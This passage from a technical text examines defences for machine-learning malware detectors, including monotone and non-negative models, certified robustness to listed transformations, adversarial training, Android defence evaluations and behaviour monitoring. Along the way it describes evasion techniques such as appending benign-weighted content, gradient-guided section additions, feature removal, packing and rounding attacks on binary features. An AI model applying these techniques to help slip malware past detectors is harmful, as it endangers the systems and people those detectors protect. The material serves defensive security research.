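Adding content can't lower the log-odds, because every term in the sum is the product of two non-negative numbers. The same holds for a neural network if none of its weights is negative and the functions between its layers never decrease, because each layer then passes on values at least as large as before. On the scale from -1 to +1, the score can only stay where it is or move closer to -1. The proof holds for any amount of added content, even if the attacker knows every weight.

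The toy classifier isn't monotone, because each imported function lowers a file's log-odds by 0.1. The sample file has 41 imports and log-odds of 4.0. With 120 imports and everything else unchanged, its log-odds would be -3.9. A developer could make the model monotone by setting the import weight to zero. Both versions of the file would then have log-odds of 8.1, so adding imports would no longer lower the score.

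The change also prevents the model from using signs that a file is benign, except where the developer can record their absence as a feature, as with a missing signature from a trusted publisher. Suppose the version with 120 imports is a real benign program that matches the malicious file in every other feature. The original model could tell them apart, but the monotone one can't. If training lowers the constant enough to clear the benign program, the malicious one passes too.

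### Tests of monotone models

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to MalConv, the raw-byte network, and to a linear model based on six-byte sequences. They trained both on two million files and tested them on 80,000. They attacked MalConv by adding an unused section to each of 1,000 malicious files and using the network's gradients to choose the section's contents.

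| Model | Accuracy | Malware detected | Files that evaded detection after additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| Non-negative MalConv | 89.4% | 88.8% | 0.6% |
| Byte sequences | 95.5% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Non-negative byte sequences | 91.1% | 88.5% | 0% |

Fleshman and colleagues made the byte-sequence model fail on every file by adding the 41 sequences with the strongest benign weights. The non-negative version gives no sequence a benign weight, so they had no such sequences to add.

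Saturation explains why 4.6% of the files withstood the attack on ordinary MalConv. Their scores had rounded to exactly 1.0, the malicious end of MalConv's scale, so the search had no gradient to follow. Fleshman and colleagues note that a persistent attacker could avoid this by removing the final sigmoid before the search. A tester who counted these files as robust would therefore have made the gradient-masking mistake described earlier.

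The 0.6% that evaded the non-negative network did so because an added section replaced some of their padding. MalConv pads short files to a fixed length with a special value, and training had made that value a weak sign of malware, probably because the malicious training files were shorter on average. Replacing padding therefore removed a little malicious evidence, so the additions broke the first condition of the proof. Random bytes had the same effect, which shows that the choice of bytes was not the cause. Fleshman and colleagues suggest giving the padding value no influence, which would prevent this kind of evasion.

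The defence lowered detection by about eight percentage points for MalConv and ten for the byte-sequence model. Fleshman and colleagues consider this acceptable because the ordinary models failed almost completely under attack. Their argument is reasonable if most malware authors adapt to the detector, but if few do, the vendor misses more malware every day in exchange for protection it rarely uses.

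Incer and colleagues found a similar drop in detection with decision trees. Their data covered 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014, and in their main comparison they tested on scans that came after the training period. At a false positive rate of about 1%, ordinary trees using all the features detected 74.6% of malware, and monotone trees using the reduced set detected 61.9%. This comparison changes both the features and the type of model, so it doesn't separate the effect of monotonicity from the effect of removing features.

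Running both models and flagging a file if either one flagged it recovered most of the detection lost by using the monotone model alone. False alarms from the two models also add up, so each needs a stricter threshold. One combination detected about 73% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1.1%. The monotone model alone caught 56%, and adding content to a file can't undo those detections. The ordinary model caught another 17%, which an attacker might still get past the detector. This combination gives up very little ordinary detection and protects about three-quarters of its detections against added content.

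After reading Incer and colleagues' paper, Microsoft deployed its first monotone models, which were logistic regressions, in Defender's cloud service in late 2018. In a post written soon after the Cylance bypass, the company said its three monotone models detected less malware overall than its ordinary ones. It ran them alongside the ordinary models and reported that, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that nothing else caught. The post gives no false positive rate, so readers can't weigh the extra detections against the false alarms.

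The post also claims that monotone models are "key to preventing" attacks like the one on Cylance. The proof supports this for the monotone models themselves, but Microsoft combines all its classifiers in a further model. If strong benign evidence can outweigh a monotone model's warning in that further model, adding content to a file might still change the final verdict. Incer and colleagues' rule avoids this problem because either model can flag a file on its own.

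Microsoft's monotone models ignore digital signatures because criminals have posed as legitimate businesses to obtain trusted certificates. The LockerGoga ransomware, for example, had a valid signature. Incer and colleagues do use signatures, but only from signers with at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data, and they checked the list of signers by hand. That list would exclude a newly invented company, but it wouldn't help if someone stole a trusted publisher's signing key.

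### What removal and rewriting still allow

Monotonicity doesn't protect a detector from an attacker who removes malicious features. Removing features is harder than adding content, because the malware may need the functions that reveal it. But a malware author with the source code can often get the same result in another way, and a packer can hide much of the original program from static analysis. Fleshman and colleagues exclude packing from their tests and suggest dynamic analysis as the usual answer.

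Sec-SVM shifted the attacker's effort in the same way. It gave larger weights to signs of malware than to signs of benign software, so the most effective attacks mostly removed features instead of adding them. Removing features may be difficult for someone who rents malware and has no source code, but perhaps not for its author. Incer and colleagues describe their aim as making evasion harder, which fits the evidence better than the phrase "a classifier that cannot be evaded" in their abstract.

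Retraining should help over time. If malware authors remove harmless features they once added as a distraction, a retrained model stops relying on those features. The features it still uses should be closer to what the malware needs to work. Retraining is necessary in any case. A monotone model trained on data up to March 2013 detected 57% of the malware that came next, but only 44% in June 2014, with more than four times the false positive rate.

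### A guarantee for a stated set of changes

Gimenez and colleagues turn the argument about additions into a general definition of robustness. The developer lists the transformations an attacker can make, such as adding a section, and a detector is robust if no series of them can change its verdict from malicious to benign. The definition puts no limit on the size of the change. Many certified defences for images assume the attacker makes only small changes, because a heavily altered picture would no longer fool a person. A program's bytes don't have to look normal to a person, so a malware author can add as much as the format allows.

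The guarantee has the same two conditions as the earlier proof, but it covers the listed transformations instead of simple additions. The detector is robust to them if none can lower a feature and the model is monotone. The proof can't cover a transformation the developer left off the list. For the 40 chosen features, the main assumption is that the attacker doesn't have the source code. If attackers find an easy new way to lower one of those features, the developer has to revise the list and perhaps drop the feature.

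Many common features fail the first condition. EMBER, for instance, records what share of a file's bytes has each value. An attacker who adds text raises the share of some values and lowers the share of all the others, although nothing has left the file. The results show how much this matters:

| Model | Features | ROC AUC | Files that withstood all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 40 chosen | 89.9% | 100% |
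| Monotone network | 40 chosen | 69.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 40 chosen | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 40 chosen | 76.2% | 100% |
| Ordinary network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |

On EMBER features, the monotone models were less accurate and slightly less robust than the ordinary ones. A vendor that switched on a monotone setting without changing its features could therefore lose accuracy without gaining any protection.

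On the 40 chosen features, the guarantee held, but the monotone network's AUC was only 69%, so nearly a third of the time it would score a random benign file as more malicious than a random malicious one. The ordinary network had an AUC of 89.9% and also withstood all eight attacks. By the rule of three, no failures in 200 files is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, and that bound applies only to those eight attacks. The monotone network's guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, as long as they use the listed transformations. For most products, that extra certainty wouldn't be worth losing 21 points of AUC.

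Gimenez and colleagues also prove that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone model on suitably processed features. This suggests that a monotone design doesn't have to be inaccurate. But they construct those features from the output of a finished detector, so the proof doesn't show developers how to find an accurate robust detector.

Their practical method, ERDALT, tries to learn such features from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker replaces calls to one Windows function with calls to an equivalent one. The count for the first function falls and the count for the second rises, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT puts a linear layer in front of a monotone network and trains it to find combinations like this sum. If $\delta_j$ is the change that the $j$-th transformation makes to the features, and $A$ is the linear layer, training pushes every $A\delta_j$ to be zero or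 more. After $n$ transformations, the total change in the layer's output is

$$A(x'-x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A\delta_j \ge 0$$

The monotone network's log-odds therefore can't fall. This is a full guarantee only if the possible changes form a finite set and training has included every possible $\delta_j$ and met the condition for each. The finite-set assumption doesn't suit features that are shares or averages, because the same added text changes them by a different amount in each file.

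With 1,033 attacked files to learn from, ERDALT raised the share of files that withstood the attacks from 82% to 96% on EMBER features. Its AUC of 93.0% was slightly higher than the ordinary network's. Gimenez and colleagues got better results with an even simpler method, training an ordinary random forest on only the EMBER features whose values never fell in any attacked file. The forest had an AUC of 95.2%, and no attack against it succeeded. It has no guarantee, and the same software toolkit seems to have supplied both the examples and the test attacks, so a new type of attack could give a worse result.

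### Training on attacked files

In adversarial training, the developer modifies malicious files as an attacker would, labels them malicious and adds them to the training set. The features and the type of model stay the same. If text from a game now appears in malware as well as in games, the model is less likely to learn that the text is a sign of a benign file.

In Gimenez and colleagues' tests, adversarial training stopped about 95% of the attacks on EMBER-based models without lowering the AUC. It was less robust than feature selection but better at separating malicious from benign files.

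The security company CrowdStrike automatically generates large numbers of modified malware files for training. These are working programs, whereas many research attacks change only the feature vectors. In *Leveraging the Dark Side* (2023), CrowdStrike claims that training on them gave "an increase of 19% in retention of malware samples at high confidence levels". This is the vendor's own figure, and the company doesn't define high confidence or say what it compared. If half of the modified files had previously kept a high-confidence score, the new share could be 59.5% if the increase is relative, or 69% if it is in percentage points. The figure also doesn't show how much margin the files kept.

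CrowdStrike's other result is easier to interpret. On a subset of files chosen to resemble real ones, detection rose from 80% to 90% at a constant false positive rate as the company added more modified files to the training data. The company doesn't give that rate, but holding it constant matters because adversarial training can make a model more likely to flag any file, including harmless ones. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) says that in earlier work, retraining on attacked files drastically increased the false positive rate. Its own method required robustness only against small changes to a PDF's structure, which kept false positives low but gave a narrower guarantee.

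### Android defences under a stronger test

A model trained on certain attacks may still fail against others. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested an ordinary neural network and seven defended versions with a new attack on yes/no features. They used 23,196 Android apps from 2011 to 2018, about half malicious, and gave the attacker full knowledge of each model.

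Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's attack first lets features take values between 0 and 1 so that it can follow gradients. It then rounds the features back to 0 or 1 one at a time, starting with the largest changes, and checks the classifier's verdict after each step. When they combined an older attack with standard rounding, at most 49% of the files got past an undefended network. With the new rounding, the same attack succeeded on every file. A tester who used standard rounding would have wrongly concluded that the undefended network could stop about half the attacks.

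The table leaves out three defences that, like KDE, add a second model to detect tampering. More than 90% of files also evaded each of these defences after at most ten changes. The false positive rates for KDE and PAD-SMA include every benign file that the second model flagged as suspicious.

| Model | False positives, no attack | Evaded with up to 10 changes | Evaded with up to 50 | Evaded with no limit |
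|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.1% | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
| KDE (adds a tampering detector) | 5.5% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM (trains on one type of attack) | 6.5% | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% |
| AT-MaxMA (trains on a mixture of attacks) | 9.6% | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% |
| PAD-SMA (trains on a mixture and adds a detector) | 10.4% | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% |

Adversarial training helped when the attacker could change only a few features. The median successful attack took four changes on the ordinary network and 30 on the adversarially trained one, AT-MaxMA. Adding a second detector helped very little by itself, because an attacker who knew about it could evade both models at once.

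PAD-SMA shows how much a result can depend on the test. In an earlier evaluation, 15 attacks that could change files without limit succeeded on less than 17% of them. A newer attack succeeded on 94.6%, but on only 3.3% when the attacker didn't know about PAD-SMA's second detector. That lower figure may not hold for a shipped product, because Skylight's work on Cylance showed that outsiders can recover a model from one.

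The results with no limit on changes may overstate the danger. Demontis and colleagues found that enough changes can make a malicious feature vector match a benign one, at which point no classifier can detect it. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi worked only with feature vectors, so they don't show how many of these changes would survive in a working app. The results for 10 and 50 changes are therefore more useful for comparing defences.

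AT-MaxMA also flagged three times as many benign apps as the ordinary network, so part of its robustness may come from flagging more apps overall. A fairer comparison would set each model's threshold to give the same false positive rate. This might reduce AT-MaxMA's lead but probably wouldn't eliminate it, given the gap between four changes and 30.

### Layers that don't use the model's features

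If an attacker can eventually move any static score, the product needs protection that works when the score is wrong. A second static model trained on similar features may fail on the same files. Behaviour monitoring is more independent because it is based on what the program does. Adding text that the program never uses may change a static score, but ransomware still encrypts files, and that behaviour can be monitored.

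Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes how Defender runs suspicious files in an isolated machine and records their activity, such as changes to the Windows registry, deleted files and network connections. Defender's models then combine this record with the static features. Microsoft says protection took 14 minutes for Bad Rabbit, ransomware that spread mainly in Ukraine and Russia in October 2017. That could be too late for the first computers to receive a file, so a product also needs monitoring on the computer itself.

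Attackers can add harmless behaviour as well as harmless text. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes monotone models that score the log of a program's actions. Each new line in the log can raise the estimated probability of malware but never lower it, so harmless activity can't cancel an earlier warning. A product can also act as soon as the probability crosses the threshold, without waiting for the program to finish. The model would still have little to detect if malware held back its harmful actions.

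The benefit of a second layer depends on how often both layers miss the same file. Suppose the static model misses 10% of modified malware and behaviour monitoring misses 20%. If the failures are independent, 2% gets past both layers. If every file that evades the static model also evades the monitoring, 10% gets past both and the second layer adds nothing. The product must also let the second layer overrule the first, which Cylance's product apparently didn't do in 2019.

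Microsoft lists several separate engines among Defender's components and places the monotone models in one of them, a cloud service that analyses descriptions of suspicious files. The number of engines alone doesn't show how independent they are, so a buyer can ask a vendor which of its engines share features.

Application control blocks every program the organisation hasn't approved, without needing to recognise malware, so changing a file's score doesn't help it run. This works well on computers that always run the same software, such as cash registers. On a developer's computer, which may run new programs every day, someone would have to approve each one. Application control also doesn't stop an attacker from misusing an approved program.

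### Retesting after each change

Each repair produces a new model, so earlier test results don't apply to it. The developer first needs to use recent benign files to reset the new model's threshold so that its false positive rate matches the old model's. Otherwise, a model that flags more files will look more robust. The developer can then repeat the test protocol for near-certain files, with new attacks designed against the repaired model, and compare how many changes the files need to cross each model's threshold. Replaying the old modified files would show only whether the repaired model detects those files.

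Monotone models allow an additional test that takes little compute. The developer adds random content to many files and checks whether the log-odds of malicious ever fall. A single fall too large to be a rounding error proves that one of the two conditions has failed, although random additions are a poor measure of an ordinary model's robustness. This test could have exposed the padding problem in the non-negative MalConv. Like the main protocol, it has to use log-odds recorded before rounding.
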